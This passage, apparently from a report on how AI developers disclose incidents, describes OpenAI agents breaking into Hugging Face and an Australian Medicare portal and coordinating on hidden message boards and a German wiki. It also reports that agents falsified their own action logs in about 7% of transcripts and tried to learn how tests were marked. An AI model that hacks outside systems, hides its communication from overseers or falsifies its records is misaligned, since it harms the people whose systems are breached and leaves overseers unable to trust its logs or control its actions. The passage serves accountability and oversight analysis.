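Other staff had seen the agents' message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Fear may not explain why the information failed to reach them. The staff who let the June test continue had investigated the alert and seem to have misjudged the danger. OpenAI also concedes that this kind of behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, just as the slow oil leak at the Guadalupe Dunes did not fit any of the agencies' categories.

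OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. It is separately reviewing how it handled the early signals.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

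Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers that would help them pass a test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was marked.

A third finding is that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. All the falsification observed was small in scale, but it means that a developer cannot rely on its logs to check incident reports in the way that a hospital reviewer can usually rely on a blood test.

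OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded its own investigation and planned remedies, so nobody from outside examined why the warnings in May and June had led to so little. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that they disclose every removal that was important to their conclusions.

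METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI gave more access than it had first agreed to. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

The investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this worry affected their judgement during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Millstone's overseer was in a stronger position because a federal order had imposed it on the company.

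Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so we have only OpenAI's word for the dates of the early warnings. The dates are probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent evidence that it missed its chance to prevent an attack, but OpenAI could still have left out something worse. METR has since called for independent investigations into what caused such incidents, including which training produced the behaviour, and into whether the planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so METR suggests that the basic facts could be published first, after narrower inquiries.

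### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed its past training and testing in response to the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so the breach went unnoticed for up to eight weeks. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, at least four weeks after discovering the breach.

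At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Checking the facts is a respectable reason for delay, since candid reporting has to be accurate as well as prompt. But owners cannot close a hole in their system until they know about it, and OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

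OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay before the public heard.

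This case also contains the best evidence for the companies' candour, because OpenAI disclosed a breach that it could probably have kept secret. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, most of which have not been publicly named.

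### The wiki that outsiders found

For about seven weeks from 11 May, thousands of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, to leave messages for one another. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reports that four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, drawing on the researchers' work and people who knew about the case. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The company disputes some of the researchers' interpretations and says it worked with outside experts in good faith (Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*).

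Reuters also established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If so, they probably knew when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The timeline in that report includes agents' messages to each other from May onwards but does not mention the wiki. OpenAI may have regarded the wiki as a separate matter, since the report was about Hugging Face, but the omission gave readers an incomplete account of how widely agents had been communicating in May. The late disclosure is harder to excuse here than in the Hugging Face case, where the main failure was late detection.

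### What regulators received

California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the state's AI law, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law does not cover incidents during the kind of testing involved. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

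The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the office will not start publishing summaries until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records, with little success. OpenAI now wants the state's law to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

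The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. A report sent in July would suggest that OpenAI was being open with the regulator, whereas one sent after reporters started asking questions would show little more than that OpenAI knew the story was coming out.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for early disclosure. European Commission officials said both companies had privately told them about their hacking incidents earlier in the summer, before the public knew. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

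### Did the companies come forward, or did outsiders force them?

The developer gave the first public account in only one of the four cases in the table, Anthropic's. That account came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The Hugging Face incident also led to OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have started its review much later.

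But the order of publication makes the companies look more secretive than they were. Australia's prime minister could announce the Medicare breach only because OpenAI had reported it. OpenAI also published the dates of its own missed warnings and let outsiders read transcripts that it could have withheld. Outsiders seem to have largely determined when the public found out, though much of the information came from the companies. The table leaves out any incident that no outsider noticed and no company disclosed, so it cannot show how often developers stay silent.

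None of this evidence isolates the effect of a safety-culture programme. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline and a published policy against retaliation long before these incidents, but nobody has reported whether its staff used them to raise concerns about the agents. Developers also had other reasons to disclose, including press coverage, official investigations and the fear that a victim would speak first. There is no similar developer without such a programme for comparison.

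OpenAI may already hold the data for a better test. Its review covers billions of training and testing runs going back to November 2025. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said the work was costing more than $500,000 a day. Like a review of patients' records, the review counts events independently of staff reports. OpenAI could publish how many of these events its staff noticed at the time, and how many of those they reported to someone with the power to stop the test. If it repeated the review after introducing its new escalation rules, it could see whether staff reported a larger share of the events they noticed. The count would miss some events if agents falsified their own records.
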